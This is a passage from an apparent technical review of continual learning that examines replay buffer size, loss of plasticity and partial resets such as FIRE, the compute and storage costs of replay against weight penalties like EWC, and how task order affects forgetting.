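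Forgetting also looks less severe in few-shot tests. With no examples, the fine-tuned network was often close to chance on old tasks, but with five it recovered much of its lost accuracy and came near the replay methods. Much of the knowledge that seemed lost was therefore still in the weights. Recovering it in practice requires keeping a few old examples and knowing which old task is coming back.

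The study's own method, foresight meta-learning, tunes the network before each task so that it can learn the next few tasks from a handful of examples. It improved adaptation on most sequences, including to tasks beyond those it had sampled, but it needs examples of future tasks. A system could get these by delaying training on each task until data for several later tasks had arrived, but it would then always be out of date.

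### How much replay is too much

In *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks*, Pitzalis, Nisioti and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of replay. Their agents controlled three simulated robots in turn: the one-legged Hopper, then Swimmer, then the two-legged Walker2d. An evolution strategy trained the agents without gradients. In each round it tried 768 randomly altered copies of the weights and moved the weights towards those that earned the most reward. Replay added 12, 192 or 288 trials on earlier robots to each round.

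| Replay trials per round | Peak reward, Swimmer (second) | Peak reward, Walker2d (third) | Lowest Hopper reward during third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 1,094 | 60 |
| 12 | 362 | 1,683 | 170 |
| 192 | 281 | 3,545 | 1,211 |
| 288 | 281 | 1,972 | 1,212 |

For the third task, 192 trials worked best. Increasing the number to 288 did not protect Hopper any better and cut Walker2d's peak by almost half. On the second task, 192 trials already lowered Swimmer's peak to 281, compared with 362 when it was trained alone.

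Replay helped new learning as well as retention here, since every replay budget beat no replay on Walker2d. Pitzalis and colleagues also ran all six orders of the three robots with 192 trials, and in every order the third task peaked higher with replay than without it. A plausible reason is that the weights stayed in a region that works for several robots, which was a better starting point.

The drop on Walker2d when the replay budget rises from 192 to 288 trials is weaker evidence, because it comes from one task order and the runs vary a great deal. The peak on Hopper was only 1,200 when it came first in this sequence, but 3,512 in the baseline trained on Hopper alone. Both runs started from scratch, so continual learning can't explain that gap, which is larger than the gap between the two replay budgets on Walker2d. Running each budget with several random seeds would show whether heavy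 replay slows learning in this setting.

### Rehearsal and the size of the model

*Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) analyses the effect of buffer size mathematically, using linear regression. The model has $p$ weights and trains on $n$ new and $s$ stored examples, with noise of size $\sigma$ in the labels. When the model has more weights than examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the analysis assumes that training finds the set closest to the previous weights.

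The formula is simplest when every task has the same ideal weights, scaled to length 1. The expected error on the newest of $T$ tasks, measured as the squared distance from the ideal weights, is then

$$\lambda^T + (1-\lambda^T)\,\frac{p\sigma^2}{p-n-s-1}, \qquad \lambda = 1-\frac{n+s}{p}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the weight space that each round of training does not change. Storing more examples reduces $\lambda$, so the first term falls. The second term rises as the number of examples approaches the number of weights, because the model must then fit every noisy label exactly with few spare weights. Once the examples outnumber the weights, the model can no longer fit the noise exactly and starts to average it out. The error becomes $p\sigma^2/(n+s-p-1)$, which falls as $s$ grows.

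With eight tasks, 3,000 weights, 1,000 new examples per task and noise of 0.02, the error on the newest task is:

| Stored examples | Error on the newest task |
|---|---|
| 0 | .040 |
| 1,000 | .0014 |
| 1,900 | .012 |
| 3,000 | .0012 |

A buffer of 1,900 does almost ten times worse than one of 1,000, but a buffer of 3,000 does well again. The same buffer can therefore help or harm new learning, depending on the size of the model.

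However, these formulas seem to leave out the conflict between tasks. The one for small models has no term for how much the tasks differ, which can't be right in general. In the earlier one-weight example, replay with equal amounts of old and new data would leave the weight halfway between the two optima, with some error on both tasks, but He and colleagues' formula gives zero error if the labels have no noise. The analysis is best read as describing the effect of the amount of data when the tasks agree.

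Their experiments with deep networks suggest more simply that storing more old data makes new tasks harder to learn. On Tiny ImageNet split into 20 tasks, the error on the last task, measured just after training on it, rose from 1.01 with no stored data to 1.05, 1.12 and 1.27 with buffers of 5%, 10% and 50%. On CIFAR-100, raising the buffer from 2,000 to 10,000 images lowered iCaRL's accuracy on the current task from 84.6% to 80.2%. But the accuracy of another method, learning without forgetting, rose from 73.4% to 74.8% when combined with the same buffers.

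Replay's lower accuracy on new tasks may come partly from the class-incremental setting. A network without replay rarely mistakes a new image for an old class, because it has stopped predicting the old classes. A network with replay still predicts them, so its accuracy on the new task can be lower even if it has learned the new classes equally well.

The choice of stored examples mattered too. On CIFAR-10 with a 50% buffer, the error on new tasks was 0.61 with reservoir sampling, 0.38 with random sampling and 0.22 with images close to their class average, compared with about 0.20 with no buffer. Typical images may interfere less with new learning because a network can fit them with smaller changes to its weights.

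### Does replay keep a network able to learn?

The CIFAR-100 experiment by Dohare and colleagues suggests that replay doesn't preserve a network's ability to learn new tasks. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) propose in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* that it does, but they mean something different by replay. Their network receives the 100 most recent examples, with their labels, as part of its input for each prediction. They tested this with a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It kept improving across 7,000 shuffled-pixel versions of MNIST, while an ordinary network with over 100 times as many weights got steadily worse.

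On a sequence of 1,000 regression tasks, two other types of network given the same memory showed no clear signs of learning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Transformer learned to work out each new task from the examples it was given, without changing its weights much. That is a promising way to stay adaptable, but the result doesn't show much about the effect of mixing old tasks into the loss. A memory of the last 100 examples also soon contains nothing from earlier tasks, so it can't prevent the network from forgetting them.

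*In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested replay of earlier tasks on a language model by running the same six tasks with and without replay. Replay had appeared to reduce plasticity in an earlier sequence of tasks, but that result changed once the training cycle included a step to consolidate what the model had learned. Plasticity also declined without replay. Two runs without replay, using the same base model and training recipe, differed by a factor of 1.6 in how much plasticity remained. The weight changes for neighbouring tasks were almost at right angles, so direct conflict between those tasks doesn't explain the decline.

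*Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argues that much of the apparent trade-off comes from how researchers measure new learning. Learning accuracy includes the effect of protecting old tasks, so any restraint on the network shows up as poor learning. The researchers instead froze the network just before each new task and trained a temporary output layer on a few examples per class. On this measure, the methods that forgot less generally adapted better to new tasks.

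The best two methods in those tests had access to all the old data, so the result may reflect the benefit of that data more than the effect of forgetting. Tests on a frozen network show that retained features are useful for later tasks, which agrees with the few-shot results for replay, but they can't measure whether the network's weights are still able to change.

### Resets that keep some of the old network

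A network that has lost plasticity can start again from random weights, but it then loses what it has learned. Shrink and perturb only partly resets the network, by shrinking all the weights and adding a little noise. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) instead choose the new weights by solving a small optimisation problem.

FIRE treats closeness to the old weights as stability. For plasticity, it asks that each weight matrix stretch no direction more than another, which is written $\widetilde W^\top\widetilde W = I$. The closest such matrix to the old one, $W$, is

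$$\widetilde W = W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

Suppose $W$ stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, so the network almost ignores the second. The exact solution keeps both directions but sets both stretch factors to 1. FIRE approximates this with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which add less than 1% to training time. After five rounds, which Han and colleagues found sufficient, the factors in this example would be about 1.00 and 0.25. The weaker direction would go from a thirtieth of the strength of the other to a quarter, so in practice the result is still far from a full reset.

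Han and colleagues tested FIRE on images, text and reinforcement learning. When image data arrived in stages, accuracy dropped sharply after each full reset but dropped little or not at all with FIRE, which usually ended up ahead. DASH, a reset guided by the data, did better than FIRE in one test with a small image Transformer. In continued pretraining of a small language model, a full reset was worse than no reset, and FIRE beat both. In reinforcement learning, FIRE beat a full reset on one of three Atari games and performed about the same on the other two.

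Continual backpropagation did poorly in the same image tests, although it had eliminated the loss of plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' experiments. Han and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods that keep a network able to fit new training data bring only limited gains in generalisation. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) also distinguishes fitting new data from generalising from it. That distinction may explain part of the disagreement, but Dohare and colleagues also measured accuracy on held-out images, so differences in setup or tuning probably matter too.

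FIRE assumes that all the old data remain available, and its claim to balance stability and plasticity depends on this. In that setting, stability mostly means giving the next round of training a good start, and any knowledge lost in the reset can be relearned. Han and colleagues did not test FIRE with limited access to old data. I expect it would do much worse there, because its measure of closeness to the old weights treats every weight equally, like the uniform penalty that failed in the two-weight example.

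An alternative that takes more computing resources is to keep many networks instead of one. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* keeps an archive of about 256 different policies for each learned task. When a new task arrives, the agent briefly tries out a varied selection from all the archives and trains from the policy that recovers fastest. The policy that was best on its original task was often not the best starting point for the next. Agents learned more tasks this way and regained old skills faster, but the number of stored policies grows with every task.

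### When the trade-off is real

Some conflicts between tasks have no solution if the network can't tell which task it faces, as in the one-weight example. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of capacity has the same effect. Joint training is a practical test for both problems. If a network trained on all the tasks at once does well on each, a good shared solution exists, so if a method fails to reach it, the method is the cause.

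In the toy model of forgetting, replay reaches the shared solution but EWC doesn't, because of its diagonal penalty. EWC's weaker learning of new tasks in this model is due entirely to the method.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that an exact Bayesian learner can adapt without forgetting. It defines forgetting more narrowly than usual, counting information that an update destroys but not changes of belief that the new data justify. In the one-weight example, a Bayesian learner would settle between the two tasks and do badly on both, without forgetting anything in this sense. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on tasks that conflict. In the paper's experiments with deep networks, some forgetting went along with more efficient learning, so a method that reduces forgetting to zero may be slower to train.

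### A test that would separate the causes

The missing experiment would compare the protected copy, the unprotected copy and the fresh network throughout a sequence of several hundred tasks. It would test EWC with and without decay of old importances, and replay at 5%, 25% and 50% of each batch, with several random seeds for each. Each method would run with and without a reset such as FIRE, using either all the old data or a buffer of 500 examples. Joint training on the same tasks would show how much conflict is unavoidable.

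If the unprotected copy keeps up with the fresh network but the protected one falls behind, the protection is too strong and a weaker setting should help. If both copies fall behind, the network has lost plasticity, and changing the penalty strength or replay ratio for the new task will not fix it. The small-buffer runs are the most important test of resets because they would show whether a reset can restore learning without erasing tasks the system can no longer retrain on.

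## What each method costs in training time and storage

Some of the comparisons above gave replay more computation than the methods it beat. In the 2019 split MNIST tests, for example, generative replay processed twice as many images per training step as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) or synaptic intelligence (SI).

Extra computation can't explain all of replay's lead. Training longer on 8s and 9s doesn't teach a network to tell them from 1s, and longer training on new data alone can make forgetting worse, as it did on Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated digits. Computation matters more when replay's lead is small, or when the choice is between plain replay and a more elaborate version.

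### What each method adds

Training computation can be measured in passes, where one pass is the forward and backward steps for one training example. The backward step computes the gradients and takes about twice as much computation as the forward step, according to *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023). Running an example through a network without training on it therefore takes about a third of a pass.

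| Method | Extra work per training step | Extra work per task | Storage between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | One pass per replayed example | Choosing examples to store | The stored examples |
| EWC | A few operations per weight | Fisher pass over the task's data | Two numbers per weight |
| SI | A few operations per weight, including the running sum | Updating the importance values | Two numbers per weight |
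| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | A third of a pass per new example, or almost nothing if the old outputs are already recorded | One forward run over the new data, if recording in advance | Nothing beyond the network |
| Generative replay | Generating and labelling each sample, then one pass on it | Training the generator | The generator's weights |

The amount of computation the Fisher pass adds depends on how it is done. Suppose a task has 10,000 examples and training goes over them ten times, for 100,000 passes. Estimating the Fisher information from 500 examples, with one sampled label each, adds 0.5%. The exact version needs a backward computation for every class, so with 100 classes the same 500 examples take the equivalent of about 33,500 passes, a third of the training computation. Van de Ven and colleagues warn that the Fisher information can take a lot of computation and that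 running estimates like SI's often take much less. This holds for the exact version, but with sampled labels the difference can be negligible.

The EWC penalty itself adds little computation when batches are large. In a fully connected layer, training uses each weight about three times per example, so a batch of 128 examples takes about 384 operations per weight. The penalty adds about three operations per weight whatever the batch size, so it would double the work for a batch of one example.

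Generative replay can take far more computation than replaying stored examples. If a diffusion model as large as the classifier takes ten denoising steps per image, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Masip and colleagues, generating each image takes about as much computation as 3.3 training passes. Labelling the image takes another third of a pass and training on it takes one, for a total of 4.7, compared with one for a stored image. This total excludes training the generator. None of the timing experiments below includes generative replay.

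With large images, a replay buffer can need more storage than EWC. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) gives the size of an uncompressed ImageNet photograph as 150,528 bytes, so a buffer of 20,000 takes about 3 gigabytes. EWC stores two numbers per weight, which would take about 0.2 gigabytes for ResNet-50, a common image network with 25.6 million weights. However, Prabhu and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing the replay samples for CLEAR, a continual-learning image benchmark, cost about 2 cents a month, while one training run on it cost about $100. Computation is therefore the larger expense unless the law or a small device limits the buffer.

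### Ten equal tasks

This comparison assumes ten tasks with equal amounts of data and the same number of passes over the data throughout. Training on one task's data alone takes one unit of time.

| Strategy | Cost of the tenth task | Total for 10 tasks | Total for 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| LwF, running the old model at every step | 1.3 | 13 | 26 |
| Replay batch as large as the new batch | 2 | 19 | 39 |
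| Replay of a stored fifth of all old data | 2.8 | 19 | 58 |
| Replay that trains on every old task as much as the new one | 10 | 55 | 210 |
| Retraining on everything after each task | 10 | 55 | 210 |

The second and third kinds of replay need more computation with every task, so a comparison over ten tasks can understate how much they will eventually need. Fully balanced replay processes as many examples as retraining from scratch, so it saves computation only if the network needs fewer passes when it starts from its old weights. A fixed-size replay batch avoids this growth, but by the tenth task each old task gets a ninth as much training as the new one.

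Training once on all ten tasks at the end would take 10 units of computation, about half as much as training with a fixed replay batch. Continual learning saves computation only when people need an up-to-date model along the way.

### The same budget for every method

Prabhu and colleagues gave every method the same amount of computation and let it keep all the data it received. Each method started with 1.2 million stored ImageNet photographs, and photographs from 1,000 more classes then arrived in 20 steps of 60,000. At each step, the baseline could train for 400 iterations of 1,500 images, which covered at most about half of the stored data.

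The baseline, plain replay, drew batches from everything stored, with equal numbers from each class, and used the ordinary loss. Methods that did extra work per iteration got fewer iterations. Distillation got 267, and rules that ran three times as many images through the network to select the best third got 200.

No method consistently beat the baseline. When new classes arrived one group after another, the baseline averaged 64.9% and the best kind of distillation about 64%. The gap was much larger on 580,000 landmark photographs that arrived in the order people had uploaded them, where the baseline scored 35.7% and distillation 26.4%. Giving every method four times the computation cut the final gap on the landmarks to 3.9 points, so distillation had scored lower mainly because it ran too few iterations.

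Distillation had slightly too few iterations. If the old model's forward run takes a third of the compute of a pass, distillation takes 4/3 as much compute per iteration and should have had 300 iterations, not 267. The shortfall might explain the one-point gap, but hardly the nine-point gap on the landmarks.

These results show that the simplest version of replay can beat more elaborate ones when all get the same computation. They don't settle whether replay beats a weight penalty, because Prabhu and colleagues tested neither EWC nor SI.

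### Data that keep arriving

In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) penalised slow training by having new photographs keep arriving while the network trained. They used 39 million photographs in time order, and the network had to work out which of 712 possible locations each was taken in. A method that needed twice as much computation as plain replay could train on only every second batch, and in the meantime it made its predictions with older weights.

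All the methods trained on 128 new and 128 stored images at a time, so each method in the table is an addition to replay. Accuracy was measured on incoming photographs before the network trained on them, with a buffer of 40,000 images.

| Addition to replay | Computation relative to plain replay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20.3% |
| LwF | 1.33 | 18.7% |
| Riemannian walk, a weight penalty | 2 | 16.1% |
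| Choosing diverse examples for the buffer | 6 | 9.1% |

Ghunaim and colleagues then slowed the stream so that the methods that needed more computation could keep up. Riemannian walk now beat plain replay, but this ranking did not account for computation, because plain replay was idle half the time. When plain replay used that time for extra training steps, it did far better than Riemannian walk.

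The accuracy measure rewards adapting to the next photographs and does little to measure how well the network remembers old ones, which is what a penalty is meant to improve. Plain replay's training time of 1 includes processing its memory batch. A penalty without replay would process half as many images, so it could keep up with a stream nearly twice as fast, on which replay would have to skip batches. Ghunaim and colleagues did not test this.

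Another 2023 comparison, *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* by Soutif–Cormerais, Carta and colleagues, gave each replay method the same number of training passes per incoming batch. On CIFAR-100 in 20 class-incremental tasks, plain replay ended at 28.2% accuracy and the best method, replay with LwF, at 30.4%. The same training on shuffled data reached 35.3%. The methods still used different amounts of computation, because LwF also had to run the old model, and one method replayed 118 images at each step while the others replayed 10.

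### When storage is plentiful

Because storage is inexpensive, more recent work has examined how much of the old data is worth replaying. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) varied the buffer on class-incremental CIFAR-100 from 20 images per class, 4% of the data, to 400, or 80%. At 20 images, plain replay averaged 48.6% accuracy and FOSTER, which enlarges the network, averaged 66.2%. At 400 images they averaged 75.7% and 77.3%, although FOSTER took four to five times as long to train. FOSTER's advantage over plain replay therefore fell from 17.6 percentage points with the smallest buffer to 1.6 with the largest.

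Cho and colleagues also compared plain replay with retraining from scratch on the same stored data:

| Stored images per class | Continuing from the old weights | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| 200 | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 300 | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 75.7% | 78.9% |

The old weights still contain information about the discarded images, which helps when the buffer holds less than about half the data. With more data stored, training from scratch works better, probably because the continually trained network has become worse at learning. A proposed method partly resets the weights during each task and then averages them over training. It scored 77.7% with 400 images per class and took about as much training as plain replay.

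In one language-model test, training on eight tasks took about 137 minutes without replay, 315 minutes when replaying a fifth of the old data, and 449 minutes when replaying four fifths.

*Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) used a fixed-size replay buffer, so the storage and training time that replay needed were proportional to the buffer's size. Updating a detector for new image generators this way took significantly less computation than retraining it on all the data.

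### Processor time in a forecasting benchmark

*Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting* (Hallak and Kem, 2025) compares the training times of replay, LwF, SI and two forms of EWC on the same problem. In federated learning, several participants train on their own data and share only the resulting weights. The participants here were 12 air-quality stations in Beijing, and the tasks were 11 successive seasons. The network forecast temperature, fine-particle pollution or wind speed six hours ahead.

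Ordinary EWC calculated importance once, after the initial training, while online EWC updated it after every season. The table shows how much more processor time each method used than sequential fine-tuning, calculated from the reported averages over five runs.

| Method | Temperature | Pollution | Wind speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | +52% | +67% | +61% |
| LwF | +17% | +23% | +29% |
| EWC | +18% | +31% | +27% |
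| Online EWC | +25% | +33% | +31% |
| SI | +20% | +25% | +33% |

Hallak and Kem describe SI and online EWC as computationally intensive, but in their own measurements SI took about as long as EWC and LwF. The differences among these methods were mostly smaller than the variation between runs. Replay clearly took the longest.

Replay had the lowest final error on all three forecasts. Its error was 3.6% lower than the next best method's for temperature, 0.4% lower for pollution and 0.8% lower for wind speed. It also used at least 20% more processor time than any other method. Hallak and Kem did not give the other methods that extra time, so we can't tell whether replay would have kept its small leads on pollution and wind speed if they had.

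### Why timings disagree

By the arithmetic above, a weight penalty should add less than 1% to training time for a batch of 128, yet Hallak and Kem measured about 20% to 30%. The penalty would take up a larger share of the computation if the network or batches were small, or if the code handled the weights in many small pieces. Larger batches and convolutional networks, which reuse each weight at many positions in an image, reduce that share to almost nothing.

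The time replay adds to training depends on the hardware. A graphics processor with spare capacity can process 20 images in nearly the same time as 10, so a small memory batch may add little to the running time. On a single processor core, the same batch can nearly double the running time. Even on the same machine, the added time can vary between studies because implementations differ. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), training on one processor thread took 1.0 minute without replay, 1.4 minutes with replay in a separate phase and 8.6 minutes with replay mixed into training, based on one run of each.

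With early stopping, which ends training once accuracy on held-out data stops improving, methods can also differ in how many passes over the data they need. If a penalty makes each step 1% slower but the network needs 12 passes instead of 8, training takes about 50% longer. Comparisons that fix the number of passes miss this difference. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports relative running times but warns against treating them as benchmarks, since they depend on the hardware and the implementation.

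Most published timings also leave out tuning. Under De Lange and colleagues' rule, a penalty strength that has to fall from 400 to 100 requires three training runs on that task, plus at least one fine-tuning run to set the target. A penalty that adds almost no time to a single run therefore takes at least four times as long as plain training. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues ran 200 trials for each method to choose its settings.

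### How to report cost

A comparison should count computation in passes and include everything a method does. *Continual Learning on a Diet* (2024), for example, counts the calculation of importance values as part of the training budget. For generative replay, the count should also include training the generator and producing its samples. The number of passes does not depend on the machine, but it leaves out delays from memory and poor parallelism. A comparison should therefore also report running time, along with the hardware, the batch size and the time sequential fine-tuning takes on the same machine. *Continual Learning in the Frequency Domain* (2024) reports running time, arithmetic operations and peak memory.

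Comparisons should measure storage in bytes, whether it holds images, importance values or old copies of the network. *LibContinual* (2025) applies a single storage budget to all of these. Comparisons should also match training time. In *Layers Matter*, the largest replay buffer, 6,200 images, took about as much space as the extra numbers EWC stores for the small network, but replay processed twice as many images per step and still scored lower than EWC. Matching training time alone can mislead too. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes a method that trains for the same number of epochs as the method it extends but needs about twice the storage.

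Comparisons should report the computation used for each task as well as the total, because two methods that both use 19 units over ten tasks can use 39 and 58 over twenty. Reporting accuracy at several computation budgets would also be more useful than reporting it at one. When a penalty method is compared with replay, each budget should let the penalty method use its spare computation for extra training or for tuning the penalty's strength, whichever works better on held-out data from the current task.

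## How the order of tasks changes the results

Comparisons usually present the tasks in a single order, even when they give every method the same computation and storage. Ten tasks have 3,628,800 possible orders. A robot or a spam filter has to learn its tasks in whatever order they arrive, so a ranking of methods that holds for only one order is of little use in choosing a method for it.

Most theory about task order concerns plain sequential training, with no protection against forgetting. It explains why some orders are better than others, and experiments show how much of this carries over to methods that protect old tasks.

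### Learning as projection

When a linear model has more weights than a task has examples, many weight settings fit the task perfectly. With two weights and one example, those settings form a line. Gradient descent, run until it converges, moves the weights to the nearest point on that line, called a projection. In the toy model of forgetting, training moved the weights first to the nearest point on task A's line, $w_1+w_2=1$, and then to the nearest point on task B's line, $w_1=0$.

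Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, use this picture to study task order when all the tasks have a common solution, so that every solution line passes through one point. If the next task's line makes an angle $\theta$ with the current one, training on it multiplies the distance to the common solution by $\cos\theta$. An angle of 30° therefore reduces the distance by 13%, and an angle of 60° halves it.

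Suppose three tasks have solution lines at 0°, 30° and 60° that meet at a common solution. The weights start on the first task's line, at distance 1 from the common solution, and a task's loss is the squared distance from the weights to its line. Three of the six possible task orders are mirror images of the other three.

| Order | Distance to the common solution after each task | Final loss on the 0°, 30° and 60° tasks | Mean loss |
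|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30–60 | 1, .866, .75 | .422, .141, 0 | .1875 |
| 0–60–30 | 1, .5, .433 | .047, 0, .047 | .031 |
| 30–0–60 | 1, .866, .433 | .141, .047, 0 | .0625 |

The order 0–30–60 puts similar tasks next to each other and ends with six times the loss of 0–60–30. All of that loss comes from forgetting, because the model fits each task perfectly when learning it.

The other two orders finish at the same distance from the solution, but one has twice the loss of the other because they end on different tasks. The 30° line is close to both of the others, so weights that end on it nearly solve all three tasks. Weights that end on the 60° line are far from the 0° line.

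A gradual order does better during learning. In the order 0–30–60, the loss on each new task just before training on it is .25 and then .1875. In the order 0–60–30 it is .75 and then .0625, nearly twice as much in total. In this example, by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to the solution falls at each step by the loss on the new task, so an order that ends closer to the solution must have a larger total loss along the way. Tsipory and colleagues suggest placing similar tasks next to each other when a system has to make good decisions while it learns, and dissimilar tasks next to each other when only the final average matters.

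### Dissimilar neighbours

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, ran the first systematic experiments and found the same pattern, although they had expected a network to forget least when each task resembled the one before it. They began with networks that sorted pictures of stripes into two categories. Swapping the last two tasks in a sequence of three changed average forgetting by 11 percentage points and average accuracy by 6. In sequences of six tasks, changing the order altered the results significantly more than retraining with a different random seed.

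Bell and Lawrence then treated the tasks as points on a map and looked for the shortest and longest routes that visited each point once. For the striped images, they knew the true distances between tasks. For a more general method, they trained a network on one task and measured how sharply its loss curved in the direction a second task first moved the weights. They used this curvature as the distance from the first task to the second.

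In the image tests, each task was to tell apart two randomly chosen classes. Each sequence had five tasks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten for CIFAR-100. The table shows how much less the network forgot on the longest route, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Data | Compared with the shortest route | Compared with a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Striped images | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | 9.8 | 5.3 |
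| CIFAR-10 | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The longest route beat the shortest one significantly on all four datasets, but it beat a random order significantly only on MNIST. Someone who already shuffles tasks at random therefore has only a modest amount to gain. The effect was also smaller with ten tasks than with five, though the datasets differed too. For CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives the gain over the shortest route as 1.1 points, but its table gives 10.5, which fits the gaps between each route and the random order.

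### Typical tasks last

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derived a formula for the final error that depends only on how similar the tasks are and in what order they come. In their model, a few hidden factors generate both the inputs and the correct outputs of every task. The matrix $S$ holds the similarity of the inputs for each pair of tasks, with ones on its diagonal, and $Q$ does the same for the way outputs depend on the hidden factors. When the inputs have many more dimensions than there are hidden factors, the expected final error, summed over all tasks, is

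$$E = \lVert Q^{1/2}\,(I+U)^{-1}\,U^\top \rVert_F^2$$

where $U$ keeps only the entries of $S$ above the diagonal, $U^\top$ is its mirror image below the diagonal, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Reordering the tasks changes which entries lie above the diagonal, and so changes the error.

The formula becomes simple arithmetic if the outputs depend on the hidden factors in the same way for every task. The model already produces part of the right answer for a new task because the new inputs resemble old ones. Training adds the missing part, which also changes the model's output on every similar old task.

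In a chain of three tasks, A and B have similarity .5, B and C have similarity .5, and A and C have similarity .25. If the model learns them in the order A, B, C, training on A brings the output on A to its correct value, 1. This also gives an output of .5 on B, so training on B adds the other .5. The output on C is then .5, with .25 from A and .25 from B, so training on C adds another .5. Training on B and C raises the output on A to 1 + .5 × .5 + .5 × .25 = 1.375 times the correct value, and training on C raises the output on B to 1.25 times the correct value. The summed squared error is .203.

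In the order A, C, B, the tasks contribute 1, .75 and .125 respectively. The final outputs on A and C are 1.25 and 1.06 times the correct value, and the error is .066, a third of the .200 that results from starting with B. The best order puts the two dissimilar tasks first and ends with B, the task most like the others.

For two tasks with similarity $\rho$, the formula reduces to $\rho^2(1-\rho)^2$, which is zero when the tasks are unrelated or identical and largest when $\rho=0.5$. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) note in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* that forgetting has also been greatest at intermediate similarity in experiments with neural networks.

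Li and Hiratani conclude from their formula that tasks should run from the least typical to the most typical, and that adjacent tasks should be dissimilar. In simulations with random similarities between tasks, the first rule clearly beat a random order only when the tasks were strongly similar on average. Their derivation of the second rule assumes a long enough sequence. With five tasks in a chain, the worst order had about seven times the error of the best.

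"Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks" tests two rules, which are to put the most typical tasks last and to avoid placing similar tasks next to each other. The experiments used binary image-classification tasks from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the network was told which task it faced. To estimate similarity, a network was trained on each task and its error measured on the others without further training. For seven tasks this takes seven training runs, whereas there are 5,040 possible orders to try. Both rules gave better results than their opposites and the average over random orders, and putting typical tasks last worked slightly better than keeping similar tasks apart.

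Lin and colleagues found a similar rule with different mathematics. They derived the exact expected error for linear models with more weights than training examples, assuming random inputs and a separate ideal weight vector for each task. The later a task comes, the more its distance from the others contributes to the final error. If the ideal weight vectors all have the same length, the best order therefore starts with the task that differs most from the rest.

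### Choosing an order in practice

These rules assume that all the tasks are known before training starts, which isn't possible when the stream is unpredictable. *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in between, where an organisation collects the day's tasks and trains on them overnight. The organisation can choose the order of tasks within each batch, but not the order of the batches.

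Nguyen and colleagues first examined what makes one task sequence easier than another. They used an existing score that estimates how well a trained network's features suit a new task, without training the network on that task. Total forward transferability is the average of this score when the current network is scored on the next task at each step of the sequence. Total reverse transferability scores the final network on each earlier task.

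One study tested four replay methods on 20 random task orders, with buffers of 360 to 3,600 examples. The correlation between final accuracy and two measures, one of them forward transferability, was at least .5 in more than 70% of the settings. It was weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where forward transferability often had no statistically significant relation to accuracy. Computing either measure requires training through the whole sequence, so neither can be used by itself to choose a task order.

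Their selection method therefore uses a shortcut, training a small network on each task with 20 images per class and scoring it on all the other tasks. It then repeatedly picks the task whose network transfers worst to the tasks that remain. The aim is to learn hard tasks first, but a task that transfers badly to all the others is usually also atypical, so the result resembles Li and Hiratani's rule.

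On split CIFAR-100, with DER++ and a buffer of 360 images, the selected order beat a random one for a single batch of 20 tasks and for four batches of five. One image per class was almost enough to choose the order. Nguyen and colleagues tested the selection method only with DER++, so its benefit may be larger or smaller with a weight penalty.

### Where greedy ordering fails

An even simpler rule is to train next on whichever task the current model does worst. Tsipory and colleagues compared this greedy rule, and a similar one that picks the task requiring the largest weight change, with random orders. On 50 random regression tasks, the greedy rules reduced the average loss faster. They also beat random orders on 50 binary classification tasks made from CIFAR-100. In those tasks, a classifier was trained on features from a frozen network, with a uniform penalty keeping its weights near their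 previous values. Estimating the losses from 1% of the data worked about as well as using all of it.

There is also some theoretical support for the largest-change rule. Suppose each task leaves only one direction in weight space undetermined, and distance to the common solution is measured as a fraction of the starting distance. The rule's final distance is then at most the square root of the best achievable distance. For example, if the best order leaves 1% of the starting distance, the largest-change rule leaves at most 10%.

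But for tasks in general, a single greedy pass can fail badly. Tsipory and colleagues constructed collections of tasks on which both greedy rules end with an average loss of at least $\frac18-\frac{1}{4d}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and 1 is the largest possible loss. With 999 tasks and 1,000 weights, the loss is about 0.125 or more. Each projection still moves the weights closer to the common solution, but the average loss slowly rises, because moving closer does not guarantee a lower loss until the distance is very small.

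Random orders can't fail in this way, because their expected loss after $k$ tasks is at most $13/\sqrt{k}$, whatever the tasks are. This bound is weak for short sequences, dropping below 0.125 only after about 10,800 tasks, but it goes to zero, while the greedy loss on the constructed collections does not.

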